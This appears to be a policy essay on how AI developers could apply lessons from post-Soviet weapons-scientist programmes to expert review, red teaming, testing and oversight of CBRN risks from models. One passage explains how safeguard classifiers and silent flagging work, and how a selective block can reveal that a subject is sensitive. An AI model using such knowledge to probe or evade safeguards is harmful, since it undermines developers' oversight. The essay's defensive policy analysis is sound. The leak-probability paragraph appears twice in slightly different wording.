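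Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that success also depends on the organisation around the scientist. When the Soviet Union moved production of a biological weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, it sent documents and experienced staff, but the plant still took years to get the weapon right. Secrecy hindered several programmes by keeping specialists from talking to each other. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists but failed with biological weapons.

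Most of this evidence comes from governments that wanted large, reliable arsenals, which is its main weakness. Someone who would settle for a crude weapon that works once may need less skill. We also know more about programmes that failed or came to light than about any that succeeded in secret.

People worried about AI reply that a model can now supply some of what beginners used to learn from a mentor. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some is only unwritten, such as a trick that a technician never recorded. Some is physical, such as a steady hand. The rest is collective and comes from belonging to a group that works well together.

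AI can probably help most with unwritten tricks. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can put experts' insights into words and suggest fixes for a failed experiment, but say it cannot replace dexterity or improvisation. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't use the answers. The beginners who grew cells with only the internet for help are a reason to doubt that this is generally true, although most of them failed later steps.

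A chatbot seems least able to supply collective knowledge. It can't make a secretive organisation share information or give a team years of experience together. This limit matters most for nuclear weapons, which require a large workforce, and less for a biologist working alone. So even if AI quickly erodes practical barriers in biology, that wouldn't show it is doing the same for nuclear weapons.

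### Who can tell a developer that an answer is dangerous?

Suppose an AI developer's monitoring system flags one answer in each domain, and the developer wants to know by tomorrow whether to block similar answers. It needs someone who knows enough to judge them correctly and is legally free to reply.

Almost any virologist can advise on biological threats. No general law stops scientists from discussing published work, though a contract or security clearance might, and export rules can restrict sharing unpublished technical details with foreigners. Choosing the right virologist is harder, since a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about growing another. I would ask at least two people from different fields and note where they disagree.

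The best advisers on chemical weapons are probably people who have worked in chemical defence, treaty inspection or the destruction of old stockpiles. They can usually assess an AI model's answer from general expertise, but a former inspector must not disclose what companies revealed during inspections, and someone from a military laboratory may know national secrets. A university chemist can speak more freely and judge whether the chemistry is right, but may not know why real attempts failed.

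For nuclear weapons, an uncleared physicist can check the public physics but may not know which weapon details matter, and a weapons designer who does know usually can't disclose them. The developer therefore has to go through the NNSA, which can check the answer in a secure setting and decide what to share. This is unlikely to happen within a day, which is a strong reason to agree on indicators in advance.

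A hospital radiation physicist or a regulator grading an AI's answer on a radiological topic can usually speak freely about the science, but cannot share the security plans of places that hold radioactive sources. If the user seems to have a source, the developer should contact the authorities without waiting for an expert to grade the answer.

Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships whose staff are cleared to see both government intelligence and company data. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Either would help, especially with nuclear questions, but both need government experts with time to take part. Arnold and Mauroni report that the Trump administration has taken steps to downsize or eliminate several offices that employed such experts, including the FBI's Weapons of Mass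 Destruction Directorate. They also say that heavy secrecy can stifle debate with academia and industry.

### When the test itself is dangerous

A good test question often starts with a problem that has caused real projects to fail. The marking scheme gives the solution and explains why other plausible answers are wrong. An expert who writes 100 of these questions and marking schemes has written down some of her tacit knowledge, which helps evaluators test a model but would also help anyone who stole them. The hazard is greatest in biology and chemistry, where the need for unwritten skill helps keep people from building weapons, much as secrecy does in the nuclear field.

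A collection of published facts can still be hazardous. An expert who picks the 100 most useful papers out of 10,000 saves an attacker most of the reading. The Energy Department has a rule against collecting only publications that contain secrets, which is meant to prevent the same thing. Cleared staff who write material that may contain nuclear secrets must also submit it for a classification review, even if they took it all from the internet. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer has no equivalent legal duty, so the developer has to arrange a review itself.

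Developers can keep the questions private, publish only the scores, and use harmless substitutes when they test the same skill. They can also limit how much of the set any one contractor sees. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions and the marking scheme are any good. If a few vetted outsiders inspected the full set, they would catch many errors, and the questions would stay unpublished.

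A safeguard built from expert knowledge can also reveal some of that knowledge. If a nuclear classifier blocked one answer and allowed a hundred similar ones, the user could infer that the blocked subject is sensitive, just as they could if a scientist said "no comment" to only one question. Flagging the conversation for review without telling the user avoids this, but the user still gets the answer. When an answer would give real help with a weapon, blocking it is usually worth the small risk of confirming that the subject is sensitive.

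## Which lessons from the scientist programmes apply to AI developers?

AI developers can learn much from how governments ran the scientist programmes, especially from the mistakes. There is a much weaker case for engaging developers' own staff the way governments engaged Soviet weapons scientists, because AI staff are well paid, few of them know much about weapons, and the dangerous ability is in a model that other people can use or copy.

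### What developers could record and publish

| | What a developer could publish | Does anyone do so in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The decision each expert project should inform, and every later change | Partly: Anthropic and OpenAI publish thresholds |
| Participants | Number of experts by weapons field and type of experience | Apparently not |
| Measures of success | Experts' warnings, the fixes, and how many fixes last | Apparently not |
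| Outside review | Reviewers' names, access and full conclusions | Partly, for some Anthropic and Amazon models |
| Coordination | How many warnings it shared with other developers, and how fast | Apparently not |
| Ending | The evidence that would justify relaxing a safeguard | Apparently not |

All five American programmes began with the goal of creating civilian jobs, and most drifted away from it. According to Sharon Weiner's Arms Control Association article, the Nuclear Cities Initiative cut back to a few key projects, and its whole strategy came into question when those failed. Some changes were reasonable. Research grants, for example, quickly helped scientists who needed money at once. But job creation remained the official goal, so outsiders had trouble seeing what the programmes were really trying to do.

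AI developers change their goals too. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) describes the version of Anthropic's safety policy released in February 2026. That version added public safety goals, on which the company will grade itself, and dropped a commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a threshold. Because Anthropic publishes its policy, outsiders could see and criticise the change, but they could not stop it.

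The scientist programmes' rules for choosing participants transfer least well, because the programmes were looking for people who might sell their skills, while an AI developer needs people who can recognise when a model's help is dangerous. A quota like IPP's 60% would make little sense for a developer, as one experienced chemist may find more problems than ten inexperienced ones. Recording participants' experience by field would still be useful. If a developer reported that it had consulted 12 biologists, one chemist and no radiological specialists, readers would know where its tests were likely to be weak.

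IPP measured its success by counting participants, money from business partners, and licences and patents. A developer that reports hours of red teaming or numbers of partnerships makes the same mistake, because those figures would look just as good if the experts' advice were useless. The closest equivalent to a lasting civilian job is a fault that stays fixed. Suppose experts give a developer 40 warnings and it fixes 30 of the faults. Six months later, testers find that 24 of the fixes still work in the next model. The developer could then report that 60% of the warnings led to a lasting fix. It could inflate that figure by collecting trivial warnings, so the experts should grade each one for seriousness before anyone decides whether to act on it.

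Weiner argues for outside review partly because the programmes disclosed so little. None published its decision-making criteria, and some did not even share them with the people who worked with the scientists. A red teamer who does not know what result would delay a model's release is in a similar position. Anthropic's new policy requires outside expert review in some high-risk cases, which is an improvement, but a developer that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. Weiner's idea of commissioning competing reviews would help, particularly if someone other than the developer chose one of the reviewers. A fellowship project listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* aims to strengthen a US executive order on advanced AI in a similar way, through independent assessment and published criteria for "trusted partners".

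Reviews also need to happen early. GAO's audit of IPP's payment records came 13 years after the programme began, and a review that late would be useless for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could see decisions as the company made them, though they would also need the right to publish their conclusions.

Poor coordination wasted money and damaged trust. Weiner writes that managers from several American programmes separately asked to visit the same Russian facilities, which convinced some Russians that the visitors were mainly interested in "nuclear tourism" and spying. The programmes also shared too little information to be sure they were not paying the same scientists twice for the same work. Coordination problems outlasted the programmes. A later National Academies review, described in Defense Daily's *Report For DoD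 Says BioThreat Requirement Demands Full-Time Interagency Attention*, found that organisational boundaries still made US work against biological threats less efficient.

Poor coordination could do more harm among AI developers, because an attacker refused by one company can try another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they can share warnings. But Just Security argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, limits this sharing, and that official guidance on a particular case often takes months. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records a Senate bill, introduced on 23 July, that would establish how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of their most advanced models.

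Rules for ending a programme need the most adaptation. Government agencies had reasons to keep programmes going after the need had shrunk, as when the Energy Department funded an institute that the State Department had already graduated from its own programme. AI developers are more likely to stop too early, because safeguards annoy customers and tests delay releases. A developer should therefore say in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a safeguard, such as a trial that could have detected a worrying amount of uplift and did not. Dropping a test needs less caution, because a test that every new model nearly aces should be replaced with a harder one.

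### Could governments engage AI staff as they engaged weapons scientists?

The science centres could influence people with small grants because local wages were so low. Grants that size would not sway someone on an AI developer's salary. AI staff might still leak secrets out of anger, fear or commitment to a cause, but a research grant would do little to address those motives.

Most AI engineers also have little weapons knowledge to sell. They know how to train models, a general skill that hospitals, banks and armies all want. A smaller number have access to material that would directly help an attacker, such as test questions written by experts, records of weaknesses in the safeguards, or the weights of a model that has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Governments and companies can protect this material better by limiting and recording access than by offering staff other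 jobs.

The biggest difference is that a model is easy to copy. A scientist who moves to another country can work in only one laboratory at a time, whereas a stolen model can run in many places at once, and the original owner still has it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts the spread of digital models with helping another country build a nuclear programme, which involves moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists. Some developers also give their models away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker may not need a copy, because anyone with an account can put questions to a hosted model.

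Copying changes what a programme would have to achieve. Suppose 5,000 employees can reach a model's weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

Suppose 5,000 people have access to a model's weights and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 99%, and an engagement programme that halved each person's risk would lower it only to about 92%. Halving each person's risk is more useful with weapons scientists, because it halves the expected number of leaks and each scientist can help only so many buyers. With a model, the first leak may do most of the damage. Cutting access from 5,000 people to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak to about 5%, even if nobody became more trustworthy. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why security is a better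 investment than engagement when the secret is a file.

Only one published proposal appears to use the Moscow science centre as a model for dealing with AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Its main aim is to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, not to prevent weapons misuse. The treaty would ban some kinds of AI research, and officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and tracking the employment of people who had worked on the banned subjects. The proposal cites the science centre as a precedent for tracking employment and for offering incentives alongside penalties.

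The strongest argument for this is that the most important group may be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. They added up the contributors listed for six well-known models, got 2,708, and allowed for companies that publish no such list. A research ban would also put many of these people out of work, leaving them in a position somewhat like that of Soviet scientists in 1992. Paying them to do permitted research might persuade some not to join a secret project.

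However, the science centre is a poor precedent for tracking people. Its staff could check the work they paid for, but they had no right to ask what a scientist did the rest of the year. There would also be many more people to track outside the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, and say that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Even if it did, the treaty would let people keep using existing models, some of which already worry biologists.

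Other proposals borrow from nonproliferation without trying to engage AI staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems with a virologist's abilities would make catastrophic attacks easier. It recommends that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting model weights and improving safeguards. The US Defense Department's threat reduction work offers another starting point. DTRA, the agency that runs it, lists among its aims limiting adversaries' access to pathogens and expertise and protecting vulnerable data from hackers. Helping a foreign laboratory secure its most dangerous biological data would fit that mandate much better than paying a machine learning engineer.

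Contact between specialists is probably the part of scientist engagement that transfers best. Weiner found that American and Russian weapons scientists were eager to work together and pressed their governments to remove obstacles. The older Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 with about 30 scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several arms control treaties and presents them as a model for talks between scientists about AI. AI researchers in rival countries could discuss how to test models without exchanging the dangerous answers.

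AI companies and arms control experts are already in contact. CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), the agenda for a conference at a nonproliferation research centre in California, lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside diplomats and staff from Lawrence Livermore. The OpenAI speaker was a former Pentagon official. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, wants nuclear policy experts to help companies improve their safety frameworks and to invite AI staff to informal diplomatic meetings. He concedes that governments do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons, and that nobody has reliable tools for verifying AI agreements. Despite these problems, experts can still teach companies how past inspections went wrong.

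### Who holds developers to their rules?

Critics of the old programmes had the power to change them. When GAO found that American laboratories were keeping most of IPP's money, Congress capped their share. AI developers, by contrast, write their own rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, explaining that one company's restraint would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on. The Centre for the Governance of AI argued, in an analysis that Sofi cites, that by this logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that applies to everyone.

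Sofi likens the weapons experts hired by AI companies to treaty inspectors who answer to a chief executive and a board. The company can overrule them for commercial reasons or dismiss them. The UK's AI Security Institute employs former weapons inspectors, so Sofi goes too far when he says these experts have no counterparts in government with similar technical depth. But his main point is sound. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and inspects private chemical plants, yet it cannot make an AI company hand over its test results. Chemical companies admit inspectors because governments joined the treaty and passed laws that require it. No government has passed a similar law for AI models.

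Sofi notes that California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to publish their risk frameworks, and that New York will do the same in 2027. He says none of these laws specifically covers weapons tests. He probably understates their coverage, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and the EU's voluntary code calls for developers to assess such risks and report to regulators. Still, it is fair to say that no law requires a developer to submit the full results of its weapons tests to experts outside the company.

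Sofi wants developers to make such submissions to an independent body and to set up permanent channels to organisations such as the OPCW. The OPCW has begun to prepare for this. AiXist Consortium (2025), a nongovernmental group, reports that the OPCW met IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture in April 2024 and later appointed 15 experts to study AI. The experts' questions included governance and the signs of AI misuse, according to OPCW (2026). Every developer could use the same agreed list of such signs to identify misuse in conversations about chemistry, much as the NNSA's indicators were used for nuclear conversations.

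Biology has no equivalent group. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) described a trial run of scientific advice on AI for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the participants did not try to make recommendations. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The convention already prohibits its members from making these weapons by any method, so the ban would add little for those countries. He also suggested common global standards for testing models, which would fill a gap.

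The need for secrecy is a serious objection to sharing test results with treaty bodies. The OPCW's members include Russia, which is using a toxic chemical as a weapon in Ukraine, so a developer might reasonably refuse to send the organisation its model's most dangerous answers. The developer could instead send scores, testing methods and signs of misuse, and show the answers to its own government.

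Treaty bodies are also slow. The AI group's mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and its report came out in March 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic activated its stronger CBRN protections for the first time and OpenAI classified its first model as High in biology. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as saying that capabilities are outpacing "governments' ability to adapt". Treaty advisers are therefore better suited to setting standards that last for years than to judging whether a company should release a model next week.

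Joint teams of government and company experts could handle the urgent cases. A joint team could compare a company's suspicious conversations with intelligence the company cannot see, and reach a decision in days. Some joint work already happens. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May to give CAISI unreleased models for tests that cover biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in testing and safeguards with industry and other countries.

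Those teams would need people who are already scarce. Arnold and Mauroni describe how the United States lost places where such experts met. The Pentagon folded one of its advisory committees on threat reduction in 2019, and an annual conference on weapons of mass destruction ended after 2023. AI companies also pay more than governments, so a new joint team might take people from the government offices that still employ them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* quotes the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, on the importance of "preserving and developing that expertise". Companies could help by paying to train new specialists and by lending staff to public bodies, as long as nobody on loan judges their own employer's model.

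As a smaller step, Arnold and Mauroni suggest that Anthropic add biologists or biological weapons experts to the council of former national security officials it set up in 2025. The council would then be better able to question the company's claims about biological risk. But Anthropic chooses the members, so the council cannot replace an outside auditor.

Congress may soon have a chance to strengthen oversight. Semafor reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are drafting an AI safety bill, which Cruz said concerns catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. AI companies and advocacy groups are already commenting on the unpublished text. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that developers' expertise should inform federal safety standards but that developers should not set them alone. The scientist programmes suggest a modest addition to the bill that would require developers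 to keep records of their weapons experts' warnings and the company's responses, and give an auditor with security clearance the right to read them.
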